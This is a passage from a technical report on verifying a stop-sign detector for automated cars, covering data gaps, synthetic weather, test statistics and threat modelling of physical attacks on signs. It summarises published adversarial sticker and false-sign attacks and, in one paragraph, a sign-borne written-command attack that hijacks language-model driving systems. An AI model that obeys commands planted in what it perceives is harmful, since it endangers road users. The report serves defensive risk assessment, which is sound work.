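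The data set contains about 52,000 images in 43 classes. If the classes were equal in size, about 1,200 images would show stop signs, and the developers would hold back a fifth of these, about 240, for internal testing. The six environmental features form 1,728 combinations, so on average there would be less than one stop-sign image per combination and about one test image for every seven combinations. Hawkins reports a shortage of heavy-rain images, but most combinations of several difficult conditions must also have few or no images.

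### German images for British roads

The images come from roads in Germany, but the detector is meant for the UK. Removing irrelevant signs stops the detector from learning classes it will never need, but the data still lacks British signs that have no German counterpart. The British regulations also contain far more than 43 types of sign, so the data cannot satisfy DR4 as written.

Detection of stop signs degrades least, because both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP. Speed limit signs also look alike, but a British "50" means 50 mph (about 80 km/h), so the software has to attach the right unit. German signs usually stand on the right of the road and British ones on the left, and the detector must learn to ignore different shopfronts and advertising boards. A British test set would show how much these differences matter, and a few hundred approaches in clear weather would be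 enough to reveal a large drop in performance before testing in rain begins.

Hawkins notes that DR1 includes the camera's mounting position, but the reported check covers only performance and resolution. Position matters in bad weather because a camera behind the windscreen has a wiper in front of it, while one in the bumper collects spray from the car ahead.

To fill the gaps in the weather data, the developers use a simple mathematical model for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. The detector learns from the altered images to cope with streaks and low contrast. But these images add no new signs or junctions, and they may not include drops on the lens or reflections from a wet road. In real glare, the sensor loses part of the scene and the camera changes its exposure in response. Adding glare to a well-exposed photograph does not reproduce these effects.

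Staff check random samples of the generated images for accuracy. These checks can catch visible errors, such as garbled lettering on a sign, but an experiment by Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, suggests that they are weak evidence that an image is a fair test of a detector. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of images, one with fog from their own method and one with fog from an older method. The viewers judged the new fog more realistic in 93 percent of 440 comparisons. The researchers then trained detectors on each kind of fog, using the same depth estimates for both, and finished the training on real fog. The detectors reached a mAP of 0.272 with the new fog and 0.279 with the older kind, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

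### Hazards in the data

ISO/PAS 8800 treats a data set much like a safety-related component, with its own lifecycle. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages as requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Verification checks the data against the written requirements, and validation checks whether the data suit the intended use. The German images could pass verification against DR2 and still fail validation for use on British roads.

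The difference is easy to miss in practice. One of their examples is a requirement for at least 10,000 annotated images, which they test with 9,999, 10,000 and 10,001 images. This confirms that the images are counted correctly, but not that 10,000 are enough, which is harder to establish.

They recommend four established methods of hazard analysis for finding weaknesses in a data set. Applied to stop signs, the methods would work roughly like this:

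- A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each property of the data. "No" might reveal that there are no stop signs at night.
- Fault tree analysis (FTA) works backwards from an event such as running a stop sign in fog. One branch might end at the discovery that all the foggy images came from a single road.
- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from each step in preparing the data, such as a labeller overlooking a faint sign.
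- System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines decisions and interactions, such as a team retraining the detector on images that it also uses for testing.

If fog makes a sign too faint for the labeller to see, the image has no box for it, and a detector that misses the sign is not penalised. Its score in dense fog is then higher than it should be. Labellers can avoid this by taking the sign's position from a map or from a clear picture of the same place.

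Another hazard is leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of consecutive video frames being divided between the training and test sets. Suppose the German camera filmed each sign in 30 frames, so that the 52,000 images showed only about 1,730 physical signs. If the developers chose a fifth of the frames at random for testing, the chance that a given sign had no frames in the test set would be 0.8 to the thirtieth power, or about one in 800. Almost every sign would therefore appear in both sets. Developers should split the data by place rather than by frame.

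Abbaspour and colleagues cite research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving data sets in which the same streets appear in both the training and test data. When researchers used different locations for training and testing, mapping software performed significantly worse, and some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best no longer held.

Hawkins reduces the risk with a third data set for verification, made by people who took no part in development. It contains extra images at the extremes of each condition and combinations that experts consider difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where real photographs are unavailable, the verification team alters existing ones. If the team uses the same fog model as the developers, its images will contain the same mistakes about fog as theirs, even though the two groups work independently.

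### What each kind of test can show

No single method gives a tester real weather, control over its severity and a large number of signs. Manufacturers combine several.

| Test | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images | Measuring performance on real signs the detector has not seen | Few images of rare weather |
| Synthetic corruption | Changing one condition while the scene stays the same | The altered image may not resemble real weather |
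| Simulation | Dangerous events and the whole car's response | Errors in the models of weather, camera and road |
| Weather chamber or track | The physical camera, including a wet lens | Small areas of weather and few different scenes |
| Public roads | Natural weather and unexpected situations | Rare conditions take a long time to find |

Real images of fog are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that *Foggy Driving*, a public test set from 2018, contains 101 images. Real images also rarely come with a matching clear view of the same scene or a choice of fog severity, because photographers can't control the fog.

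Simulation makes it possible to test a detector on the same scene with and without fog. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, used the driving simulator CARLA to produce 666 scenes with about 133,000 frames, half by day and half by night. Each scene appears in clear air and in fog with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. Since the traffic and labels are identical in all four versions, any change in a detector's score between them comes from the fog. The data set labels only vehicles with four or more wheels, so it cannot test detection of stop signs or pedestrians, although the same method could be used for both.

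If the simulated car also drives, testers can see whether a late detection leads to a late stop. Schäfer and Cichon found the mapping error in their shunting locomotive this way, and still images would not have revealed it.

A test track exposes the real camera to real water, but the rainfall can differ from the intensity set on the control panel. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao et al., 2026) reports measurements at two European facilities. At CARISSMA in Germany, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced averages of 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. At PAVIN in France, a setting of 175 mm/h produced about 139 mm/h. A manufacturer that tests at a nominal 50 mm/h at CARISSMA and writes that figure into its ODD has evidence for only about 31 mm/h.

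Rain from nozzles is also uneven. Xia and colleagues measured it at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and compared the size and speed of the drops with those in about 10,000 samples of natural rain. Their two preferred paths through the area scored only 0.43 and 0.46 for realism, where 1 is a perfect match. They also checked whether a lidar responded as it does in natural rain, but did not check a camera. A camera in such an area would see a sign 80 metres away through at most about 7 metres of rain. The test could show the effect of drops on the lens, but would greatly understate the effect of rain between the camera and the sign.

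A tester can partly make up for a short fog chamber by using denser fog and a smaller sign. A sign 80 metres away in fog with a visibility of 200 metres keeps 30 percent of its contrast. In a chamber 30 metres long, fog with a visibility of 75 metres has the same effect. The sign must shrink from 75 to 28 centimetres to cover the same number of pixels. This reproduces the loss of contrast but not the scattered light from the car's own headlamps, which depends on how dense the fog is close to the car.

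Glare is easier to arrange outdoors, because astronomical tables give the minute when the sun will be behind a particular sign, yet it gets surprisingly little attention. FogDrive varies fog and time of day but not glare, and the public data set ACDC covers fog, night, rain and snow. A manufacturer whose ODD includes low sun will probably have to collect its own evidence.

Public roads provide the most realistic weather and the least control over it. Suppose, as before, that a car meets 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles, and that one approach in a hundred is foggy. Collecting 300 foggy approaches would then take 300,000 miles. Driving repeatedly past the same few signs on foggy mornings is quicker, but it mostly shows how the detector handles those signs. (Evidence from cars already in customers' hands raises separate questions, which belong to monitoring after release.)

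### Does synthetic weather predict performance in real weather?

For years, researchers measured robustness by testing models on ordinary photographs to which software had added standard artificial corruptions, such as blur, noise, snow and fog. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the results carry over to real photographs. It covers many models that assign every pixel in a street scene to a class such as road or car, all trained on the same clear images, and compares their scores on 15 artificial corruptions with their scores on real photographs from ACDC.

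Models that coped well with artificial corruption tended to cope well with real bad weather, with a correlation of 0.759 between the average scores. The correlation varied widely by condition. It was 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between artificial changes in brightness and real night scenes. Scores in artificial fog therefore account for about 12 percent of the variation in scores in real fog. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

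The poor result for night also makes sense for traffic signs. Changing the brightness of a daytime picture affects the sign and its surroundings alike. At night, a reflective sign shines in the headlamps against dark surroundings, and it may be so bright that the camera can't capture the lettering.

The study tested pixel labelling, not object detection, and its artificial fog was basic. Mohamed and Huang tested object detectors and used a better fog model, in which fog thickens with distance. They trained one detector on about 270,000 clear images from the Waymo Open Dataset, a second on the same images with artificial fog at 150 metres' visibility, and a third with a mixture of visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. In artificial fog, both fog-trained detectors did better than the one trained on clear images.

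In real fog, that advantage disappeared. On 1,140 photographs from another data set, the detector trained on clear images scored 0.065, the one trained on a single fog density 0.063 and the one trained on the mixture 0.059, the opposite of their order in the artificial test. All three scores are very low, partly because the real photographs came from a different region and camera. The effect of these differences is also a reason for caution about using German images for Britain.

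A detector trained only on the roughly 800 real photographs in the training set scored 0.255 on the real photographs held back for testing. Training first on artificial fog and then on real fog raised the score to between 0.257 and 0.267, but only after the researchers increased the learning rate tenfold. At the standard learning rate, the artificial images lowered the score.

Synthetic fog can help with training and is good at exposing weaknesses, since a detector that fails in mild artificial fog deserves investigation. The evidence for using it to approve a detector is poor. A manufacturer that wants to do so should first measure visibility during some approaches to signs in real fog, recreate those approaches synthetically and compare the misses. If the detector misses different signs in the two versions, or loses them at different distances, the synthetic results must be corrected or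 left out of the safety case. The same comparison is a good test of a simulator's credibility, which the new UN rules require manufacturers to demonstrate. The comparison must use the detector that will go into the car, because a synthetic image that works for one model may not work for another.

### Testing to the point of failure

A detector that passes a test at one fog density might still fail in slightly thicker fog. Testers can learn more by increasing the severity until the detector no longer meets its requirement. They can then compare that limit with the ODD.

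When several conditions occur together, a detector's limit is a boundary between the combinations it can handle and those it can't. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, mapped this boundary for three widely used vehicle detectors. They added fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground to 7,481 labelled road images, each at nine levels from 0 to 1. They required an F1 score of at least 0.65, which is far too low for a car but was the highest round figure that all three detectors reached in clear conditions.

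The three detectors failed in different conditions. In clear weather, YOLO11s scored 0.782, Faster R-CNN 0.734 and RT-DETR-L 0.699. In moderate fog with the lowest light, the order reversed, and only YOLO11s fell below the requirement, at 0.643. Yet YOLO11s met the requirement in the most conditions, 3,007 of the 4,201 tested, compared with 2,266 for Faster R-CNN and 489 for RT-DETR-L. Predictions of whether one detector would pass, based on another's boundary, were wrong 34.5 percent of the time. A supplier that replaces its detector with a newer model therefore cannot keep the old weather limits without testing them again.

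Three conditions with nine levels each give 729 combinations. To avoid testing them all, Li and colleagues used a statistical model that assumes similar weather produces similar scores. After each test, the method picks the combination whose result should settle the most uncertain cases elsewhere. It needed 69 tests on average and met its accuracy targets in 188 of 190 runs. In the other two runs, the detector failed in only 6 or 13 combinations, and the method overlooked one of them. Failures confined to a few combinations are the easiest to miss, and they can be the most dangerous in a car.

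The researchers also tried to predict the boundary for a new view on a known route using only a clear image. They classified 78 percent of conditions correctly, and 82 percent after four tests on the new view. Even with those tests, they wrongly passed 16 percent of the conditions in which the detector failed. Whether the method works in natural weather on new routes is still unknown.

### What a haze level of 0.5 means

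Hawkins's haze result also comes from a test to failure, which increases the haze until the detector's mAP falls below 0.9. The detector passes up to a haze level of 0.5, but the use case does not define the scale.

In the model that Panwar and colleagues and Mohamed and Huang use, each pixel in a foggy image is a mixture of the clear image and the colour of the fog:

foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour

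Here t is the share of light that gets through, and it falls with distance. If Hawkins's haze level is 1 − t and has the same value across the whole image, a level of 0.5 removes half the contrast. For a sign 80 metres away, that means a visibility of about 346 metres, as calculated earlier. On the scale that Li and colleagues use, level 0.5 means much thicker fog, with a visibility of about 100 metres, and the same sign keeps only 9 percent of its contrast.

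Under this assumption, the haze result implies a maximum speed. The table shows the greatest distance at which the sign keeps at least half its contrast, and the highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance, given a one-second delay and gentle braking at 3 m/s².

| Visibility | Distance to the sign | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 346 m | 80 m | 69 km/h |
| 200 m | 46 m | 50 km/h |
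| 100 m | 23 m | 33 km/h |
| 50 m | 12 m | 21 km/h |

A manufacturer that needs the full 80 metres would have to stop driving when visibility falls below about 350 metres. One that accepts driving at 50 km/h could continue until visibility falls below 200 metres. The same test result supports either rule, but a result reported only as "works up to haze 0.5" can't be used to set a limit until someone defines the haze scale.

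Uniform haze is a reasonable stand-in for fog on the face of a flat sign, because all parts of the sign are about equally far from the camera. It is less suitable for the rest of the image, because it fades everything equally, whereas in real fog the nearby verge stays clear while the trees behind the sign disappear. It also leaves out drifting patches, droplets on the lens and the glow of headlamps. A detector that uses the surroundings to find a sign may therefore behave differently in real fog than in uniform haze.

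DeepCert, the software behind the result, was published as a way to verify image classifiers, which label a picture without locating anything in it. Hawkins applies it to a detector that also has to draw boxes, so the safety case should explain how the test covers their placement. DeepCert can also provide formal proof, but only for the images tested and for haze as the software defines it. The table above is best read as a prediction, which the manufacturer can check with real signs in fog of measured visibility.

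### How many stop signs are enough?

Suppose a car may miss at most 1 percent of stop signs, and testers record 300 encounters without a miss. If the true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a run would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The testers can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. In general, if a detector has no misses in n independent encounters, the upper limit on its miss rate at that confidence level is about 3/n. A perfect score on the 101 images in *Foggy Driving*, if each showed a different sign, would only rule out miss rates above about 3 percent.

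An encounter here is a whole approach to a sign, however many frames it contains. The next table gives the number of encounters without a miss needed for more and less detailed claims about Hawkins's six features, assuming that testers spread the encounters evenly. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and the other three features have three.

| The miss rate is below 1 percent | Encounters |
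|---|---|
| On average over the whole test | 300 |
| At each level of each feature, such as high fog | 1,200 |
| For each pair of levels, such as high fog with high rain | 4,800 |
| For each of the 1,728 combinations | 518,400 |

The testing in the second and third rows is feasible because one encounter counts towards several claims. For example, an approach in high fog and darkness provides evidence about both conditions. But each claim is an average, so a detector could pass in high fog overall and still fail whenever high fog, darkness and a half-hidden sign coincide.

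Even 518,400 encounters are too few to give 95 percent confidence that every combination has a miss rate below 1 percent. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 percent in every combination, about 5 percent of them, or 86, would pass by chance. Reaching that confidence would take about 1,040 encounters per combination, or 1.8 million in total. A search like that of Li and colleagues might reduce the number of combinations to test by a factor of ten, but testers would have to assume that performance changes smoothly from one combination to the next.

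Software testers often use a much smaller set that includes every pair of levels at least once. For Hawkins's features this takes at least 16 tests, because four levels of rain and four of fog make 16 pairs. Such a set is useful for finding gross errors, such as a detector that never works in high fog and high rain. It supports a far weaker claim than the 4,800 encounters in the table, since it may include each pair only once. Sixteen successes with no misses are compatible with a miss rate of up to 17 percent, and even that figure assumes that the 16 cases are a random sample of what the car will meet.

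Tests chosen to cover pairs of conditions can also miss interactions among three. Fog, darkness and hidden signs have 36 combinations of levels, so 16 tests must omit at least 20. Those could easily include the case that Hawkins's experts chose as particularly difficult, a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Wiesbrock's more basic objection is that selecting tests by combination ignores how often each condition occurs, so the share of passed tests cannot be used to estimate how often the system will work in use.

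A test that allows no misses can also fail good detectors. One with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 encounters without a miss. Testers can allow for some misses by planning more encounters. To support the same claim, they need about 475 encounters if they allow one miss and about 630 if they allow two. They have to choose the number in advance, because a team that keeps adding encounters until the results meet the target will eventually pass a detector that is not good enough.

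Wiesbrock gives a formula for planning such a test. If the limit is 1 percent, a test with about 3,130 encounters has at most a 5 percent chance of approving a detector whose true rate is at the limit, and at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting one whose true rate is 0.5 percent. That is about ten times the 300 encounters that the simple rule suggests. If the detector fails and the developers retrain it on the signs it missed, they need new signs for the next test.

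### Weighting the results by exposure

Test teams include far more fog than drivers meet, because they would otherwise have too few foggy images to learn anything. The average miss rate in such a test therefore does not represent the miss rate on the road. To estimate the rate on the road, testers multiply the miss rate in each condition by the share of approaches in real driving on which that condition occurs, and add up the results. The figures below are invented.

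| Condition | Share of approaches | Miss rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Rain | 15% | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| Darkness | 13% | 0.5% | 0.065% |
| Fog | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |

The weighted miss rate is about 0.4 percent, well below a limit of 1 percent. In a test with equal numbers of images in each condition, the average would be 2.75 percent and the detector would appear to fail. The weighted rate is the better estimate of how many signs the car will miss in a year. But fog causes half of those misses, and the car misses one sign in ten in fog.

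Wiesbrock uses a hypothetical train to show that a limit on missed detections must apply to each group of people separately, not just on average. The train's detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It could meet that limit on average while missing people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin. Hawkins's robustness requirement takes the same approach to weather, and the detector in the table would fail it.

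The weights also need evidence. They should be based on the share of approaches to stop signs, not the share of hours in the year, because fog is most common in the early morning, when a commuter service runs more cars. If fog occurred on 4 percent of approaches instead of 2, and clear daylight on 2 percentage points fewer, the weighted miss rate would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 percent. An assessor needs the weighted rate, the miss rate in each condition, the number of encounters used to calculate it and the weather records for the route.

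## Deciding which deliberate attacks on cameras matter

Testers can weight fog results by how much driving happens in fog, but they can't weight attack results in the same way because an attacker chooses when and where to strike. Security engineers therefore rate an attack by the harm it could do and the effort it would take. They begin with a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

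### A threat model for the stop-sign detector

In a hiding attack, the attacker tries to make the car miss a real stop sign. In an appearing attack, the car reports a stop sign that does not exist and may brake in moving traffic. An attacker can also try to make the car mislabel a real stop sign, for example as a speed limit sign.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the detector, perhaps from a former job at the supplier, and can design a pattern against it directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know how the detector works and usually designs the pattern against a public model, hoping it also fools the car. Manufacturers keep their detectors secret, so black-box attacks are more realistic for an outsider.

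The number of vehicles an attack can reach depends largely on what the attacker has access to. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) contrasts altered scenes, which can affect any vehicle whose camera passes them, with altered lenses, which affect one vehicle. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), the attacker alters only their own car to make a nearby automated car brake for a lane change that is not happening.

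| Attack | What the attacker must reach | Vehicles affected | How people might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the sign | The sign | All, including those with human drivers | The sign is missing |
| Altering the sign | The sign | Those whose detector the pattern fools | Marks on the sign |
| Displaying a false sign | A surface visible from the road | Those whose detector the pattern fools | An odd picture |
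| Altering a lens | One parked car | That car | A check of the lens |
| Camouflaging a vehicle | The attacker's own car | Vulnerable cars that drive near it | Unusual markings |

Suppose 2,000 cars a day approach an altered stop sign, and it fools the detectors in 5 percent of them. Over ten days, the sign affects 1,000 approaches. An altered lens affects only one car, but at the rate assumed earlier, that car meets about 1,000 stop signs a year. The totals are equal, but the lens takes a year to reach that total, so a mechanic has much longer to find it than the ten days a road crew has to find the sign.

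Designing an attack can take little computing time. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an AI image generator to make pictures that detectors mistake for traffic signs but most people do not. Generating an attack took 27 minutes of computing. In a survey of 121 people, 21 percent thought the pictures showed a real sign, compared with 90 percent for genuine signs. However, only 41 percent thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so passers-by might well find them odd.

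### Turning a threat into a risk rating

ISO/SAE 21434 uses a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to decide which threats need treatment. For the stop sign, it would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers identify what needs protection, such as the car's record of the signs ahead. They also describe the damage if that record is wrong: the car enters a junction without stopping.
2. They describe a threat scenario, such as someone altering the sign so that the detector misses it.
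3. They rate the impact of the damage.
4. They list the attack paths that could bring the scenario about and rate the feasibility of each.
5. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value and decide what to do about it.

According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), engineers rate an attack's impact as severe, major, moderate or negligible, and derive the safety rating from ISO 26262. They rate feasibility as high if an attack path takes little effort. They can find attack paths by working backwards from the threat scenario or forwards from known weaknesses.

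Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues explain that deciding to reduce a risk leads to a "cybersecurity goal", while deciding to share or retain it leads to a "cybersecurity claim". For altered signs, a goal might be that the car still stops at every mapped junction. For damaged lenses, a claim might be that the remaining risk is acceptable because staff check the cameras every day. The standard requires impact and feasibility ratings but does not prescribe methods for them, so two manufacturers could rate the same sticker differently.

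The safety rating also leaves out the number of vehicles an attack affects. The severity scale in ISO 26262 measures how badly someone could be hurt, so an attack on one car's lens and an attack on every car at a junction can both count as severe. An assessor should ask for the number of affected vehicles separately.

### When the attacker never touches the car

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a risk assessment for vehicle approval in countries that apply the regulation. It defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A stop sign is not an electrical or electronic component, and no entry in the regulation's annex of threats mentions altered road signs.

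The closest entry in the annex covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet that disturbs a sensor on the gearbox. Like a sticker on a sign, the magnet changes what the sensor measures without breaking into any software. But the annex treats this as physical manipulation of the vehicle, and the matching countermeasure, preventing and detecting unauthorised access, does not address an altered sign 80 metres away.

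The regulation still gives an assessor good grounds to ask about altered signs. The manufacturer's risk assessment must be "exhaustive", consider interactions with external systems, and cover "any other relevant risk" as well as the listed threats. If a listed countermeasure does not suit the risk, the manufacturer has to find another. The manufacturer could compare the camera's results with a map, much as the annex suggests comparing data sources to detect falsified vehicle data. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) also records that a workshop for governments concluded the annex should not become the main focus or a checklist.

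The approval authority tests a sample of the security measures and concentrates on risks that the manufacturer rated high in its own assessment. If a manufacturer rates altered signs as a low risk, the authority is less likely to test the defences against them. The manufacturer has to keep the assessment current, so it should review a low rating when researchers fool a production car.

The United States has no equivalent approval, but its guidance is more explicit. NHTSA's voluntary *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) recommends that manufacturers consider "road sign modification", camera blinding and inputs that provoke false detections.

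### From research models to production cars

Feasibility ratings need evidence, and for stop signs that evidence starts with *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, which made a research classifier give it the wrong label they had chosen in all the laboratory images and in 84.8 percent of the video frames from a moving vehicle.

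The classifier only had to label the sign, not find it in the frame. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) replied later that year that such signs did not yet fool standard detectors, but later attacks did. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, using altered signs in real driving conditions.

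A successful attack on one car does not show how many others are vulnerable. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They reproduced three published hiding attacks, each in two versions designed against different public detectors. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version. They ran each combination three times.

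| Sign | Car | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Car 1 | 0 of 6 |
| Stop | Car 2 | 2 of 6 |
| 25 mph speed limit | Cars 2, 3 and 4 | 0 of 18 |

The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, far below the average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. For stop signs alone it was about 17 percent. The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, and all the cars recognised unaltered signs every time.

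Three runs are too few to rule out an attack, because one that failed all three could still have a true success rate of up to 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, on the roof of a car park. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and a camera running at 20 frames per second captures about 450 frames. At 50 km/h it would capture 72. The low speed gave the system more chances to detect the sign, so it may have made hiding the sign harder than it would be on a road.

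Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because the figure counts all sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of them.

### How memory changes the result

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars they tested kept a sign in memory after it disappeared. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had stood.

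This makes it harder for an attack to hide an object, because a single correct detection can defeat it. Suppose an altered sign misleads the detector in 84.8 percent of frames, as in Eykholt's moving-vehicle test, and the detector is right in the rest. If the errors are independent, a car that needs six correct frames out of ten would confirm the sign on only about one approach in 670, while a car that needs just one of the ten would find it on 81 percent of approaches.

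The car's memory makes hiding attacks less effective but helps appearing attacks, because one false detection can be enough to make the car register a sign that isn't there. Wang and colleagues tested a hiding attack and an appearing attack from the same earlier work on six research detectors. The hiding attack succeeded 38.9 percent of the time when they averaged its success over distance. When they accounted for the car's memory, it succeeded only 12.4 percent of the time, compared with 64.2 percent for the appearing attack.

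A manufacturer therefore can't protect the stop-sign detector simply by making the car remember every detection. Hawkins's limit on false detections allows false signs in up to 720 frames an hour even without an attacker, and a car that accepted detections from single frames would remember them all. The designers also have to decide whether a later label replaces an earlier one, for example when the car reads "stop" at 60 metres and a speed limit at 30 metres. Wang and colleagues left attacks that change the label to future work.

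Memory does not explain all of the car-park results either. Car 1 did not keep stop signs in memory, yet all six attacks on them failed. Car 2 did, and it was the only car that an attack fooled.

### Newer attacks

Ma and colleagues had a much higher success rate with appearing attacks on two production cars. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit or a false "children crossing" sign in 97 percent of runs, with ten runs per scenario. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding about memory, although the cars, signs and attacks differed. One car could not recognise stop signs, so the researchers tested false stop signs only on research detectors and in simulation. The simulated car stopped for them in all ten runs.

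In both studies of production cars, the researchers judged each attack's success by what appeared on the car's displays. The displays show whether the sign recognition was wrong, but not whether the car would have braked or driven into a junction.

Other recent physical tests resemble ordinary traffic less closely. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested research classifiers with altered signs on A4 paper. A sheet 21 centimetres wide at 10 metres fills as much of the image as a 75-centimetre sign at 36 metres, so these tests provide little evidence about a full-size sign at close range. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker's vehicle tries to divert an automated car from its route over a longer period, but the physical test used a small model car.

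Some new driving systems use models that read text as well as recognise objects, so a sign with a written command can mislead them. The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked with nothing but ink and paper* (2026) reports that such signs worked in 81.8 percent of simulated driving tests. In a hallway, a small robotic vehicle followed a sign that read "Proceed Onward", even though its output included the risk of hitting obstacles. This attack does not apply to Hawkins's detector, which only sorts signs into fixed types. However, a manufacturer that adds a language model to the car needs to include the attack in its threat model.

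### Would an attacker just remove the sign?

One objection to this research is that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can take the sign down. Removal requires no computing and works on every detector, whereas 28 of the 30 combinations Wang and colleagues tested failed. In a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), removal would have the same impact as alteration and at least the same feasibility, so a manufacturer that worries only about adversarial stickers has its priorities wrong.

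People are more likely to notice a missing stop sign than an altered one. A missing sign affects human drivers too, so someone is likely to report it. People can still read an altered sign as "stop", so they behave normally and may see no reason to report it. The attacker can also print the same pattern for other junctions, and a pattern that reliably makes one car misread a sign will probably work on others with the same camera and software.

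An attacker also doesn't need a high average success rate. Wang and colleagues tested 12 altered signs and two ordinary ones in a little over two hours per car model, using borrowed or rented cars. An attacker could do the same, discard the patterns that fail and keep one that works. The feasibility rating should therefore reflect the best attack found for that car and the effort needed to find it, rather than the average success rate of 6.67 percent.

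It is less clear whether anyone has used such a pattern maliciously on a public road. The successes described above all came from researchers' experiments, and NHTSA also cites researchers' demonstrations for its list of sensor risks. These experiments show that attacks are possible but don't measure how often they happen. People have used cruder methods on public roads. In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

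Even a thorough search could miss cases. After a crash, an investigator might take an altered sign for ordinary vandalism, or find that someone has already cleaned it. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to report the results of their monitoring, including new cyberattacks, to the authority or its technical service at least once a year. Those reports could provide better evidence if manufacturers count altered signs as attacks.

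The objection is convincing for hiding attacks at permanent signs. A reliable map, or a system that detects crossing traffic, reduces the risk from both missing and altered signs, so a manufacturer can treat the two together. The objection is much weaker for appearing attacks. Putting up a real stop sign where none belongs is the crude equivalent, but it attracts attention because it also stops human drivers, whereas a picture that only cameras mistake for a sign does not stop them.

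For a Level 4 car with a map of permanent signs, a defensible set of ratings might look like this.

| Threat | Impact | Feasibility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removes a permanent sign | Severe | High | Reduce, using the map and detection of crossing traffic |
| Someone alters a permanent sign | Severe | Medium; two patterns worked on one of two production cars | Reduce, using the same measures |
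| Someone alters a temporary sign | Severe | Medium | Reduce separately, because the map may not show the sign |
| Someone displays a false stop sign | Major | High; similar attacks worked on two production cars | Reduce, and test at normal road speeds |
| Someone damages a lens | Severe | Low, because the attacker must reach each car | Retain, if daily checks find the damage |
| Someone camouflages a vehicle | Major | Low | Retain, and review if a test on a full-size production car succeeds |

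The impact ratings would differ for a Level 2 car. Its driver can still read an altered stop sign, so a hiding attack is less dangerous as long as the driver is watching the road. An appearing attack can still make the car brake before the driver can react if sign recognition controls the brakes. If sign recognition only controls a dashboard symbol, a false stop sign may just confuse the driver.

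## Measuring and proving resistance to attack

How easily an attacker can fool a car with an altered stop sign depends on the best pattern they can find for its detector. Testers with access to the detector can search for that pattern mathematically. They decide which changes an attacker could make to an image, then look for the one that causes the largest detection error. Any harmful change they find shows that the detector is vulnerable. If they find none, it may still be vulnerable, because the search may have been too weak. A proof can rule out harmful changes that a search might miss, but only among the changes it covers.

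### Searching for the worst change

During training, a loss function gives each output of the detector a number, which is high when the output is wrong. Training adjusts the detector to make the loss small. An adversarial test leaves the detector alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all images x′ in A(x)

Here x is the original image, y the correct answer, f the detector and L the loss. A(x) is the set of altered images that the threat model permits.

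The loss reflects the attacker's aim. For a hiding attack, it rises as the detector loses confidence in a real sign, and for an appearing attack, it rises as the detector reports signs that don't exist. The set A(x) reflects what the attacker can do, and testers usually define it in one of these ways.

| Permitted change | Definition | Rough equivalent on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded | Any change to any pixels, as long as its total size is at most ε | Faint noise over the whole picture |
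| Patch | Any change inside a region of a given size, and none outside it | A sticker |
| Transformation | One operation with a setting in a stated range, such as rotation by up to 10 degrees | A tilted sign or different light |

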